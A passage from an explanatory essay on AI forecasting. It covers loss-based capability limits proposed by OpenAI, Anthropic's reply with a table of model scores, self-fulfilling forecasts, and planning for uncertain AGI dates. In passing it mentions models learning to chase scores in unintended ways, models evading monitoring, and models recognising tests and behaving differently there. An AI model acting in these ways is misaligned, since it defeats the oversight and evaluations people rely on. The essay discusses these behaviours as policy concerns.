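OpenAI proposed such a limit when it published its loss figures in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree not to pass a certain level, based on loss and other measurements, until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone that might allow them to pass it is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters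 report that the proposal doesn't settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index:

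| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It might also have encouraged companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue high scores in unintended ways.

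Kaplan prefers a combination of measures. He would test finished models for general capability and for the ability to evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up research, and have outside auditors work inside companies. He would also make companies wait before using a new model to build its successor. The combination covers more of the ways AI can improve, but it is harder to turn into a rule. If capability passes its limit and the monitoring tests look fine, somebody has to decide which result counts. Pachocki's proposal also mentions "other measurements", so the two men may disagree less than the headlines suggested.

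The spacing between successive limits would also need care. Some text is unpredictable for any model, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. OpenAI expects that near this floor, smaller falls in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals of loss would then allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

### Forecasts that change events

Forecasts can affect how quickly a technology develops. Sarma and colleagues use the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips. Chip companies then planned around it, because any company that fell behind its pace would lose to competitors. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The shared target helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their plans.

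A forecast that AGI will arrive soon can attract money and talent, which may bring AGI closer. It can also cause alarm and lead governments to slow development. If a forecast of 2029 persuades them to restrict training and AGI arrives in 2035, the forecast will look wrong, even though it might have been right without the restrictions. A forecast of a distant date can discourage investment or make people complacent.

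Charts have similar effects. Lee thinks METR's chart, especially the point for Claude Opus 4.6, did much to create the impression that AI was accelerating, even though the measurement was very uncertain. Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that many people had taken METR's first study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, although the study contained little evidence about AGI. An investor who made the same mistake might have put money into AI because of it.

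Companies already have reasons to raise their benchmark scores, but a rule that imposes a limit on the score gives them a reason to stay just below it or to argue for a different test. OpenAI expects future models to become better at recognising when they are being tested, which may make their behaviour in tests a worse guide to their behaviour elsewhere. A planner can make the results harder to distort by using several indicators and keeping some of the tests secret.

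### Planning without a single date

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the idea that AGI is a single threshold. It argues that AI affects society gradually, as people and organisations learn to use it, and that no one level of ability will suddenly change everything. On this view, a countdown to AGI is as mistaken as a date for it. The essay recommends that planners track how people use AI and make institutions resilient to many kinds of failure.

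AI's uneven abilities support part of this view. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of fields might be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields make up the other 20%. They still argue that AGI is a coherent target if it means matching experts at every task. That definition resolves the ambiguity, but it doesn't make the date useful, because an AI could cause mass unemployment or help with a cyberattack long before it mastered the last few tasks.

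This objection applies less to triggers than to dates, because a trigger needn't mention AGI. A government can decide to strengthen hospital networks when AI completes a certain kind of attack in tests, whatever else the AI can or can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that success in a test doesn't show how much harm an attacker could do against real defences. This is a reason to make the tests realistic and to monitor actual incidents as well.

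The philosopher Toby Ord still uses dates but argues for planning across a broad range of them. Suppose a foundation gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2030, a 50% chance in the 2030s and a 30% chance later. Its median date is about 2036, but if it planned only for that year, it would neglect emergency measures that could matter in 2028. It might also reject a ten-year programme to train researchers, even though there is about an even chance it would finish before AGI arrived.

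Under Ord's approach, a planner divides money between projects that produce results at different times. The foundation could pay for emergency measures now, start a small training programme, and use indicators to decide when to move money between them. Emergency measures would deserve a larger share if time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months through 2027, and the training programme would if the doubling slowed.
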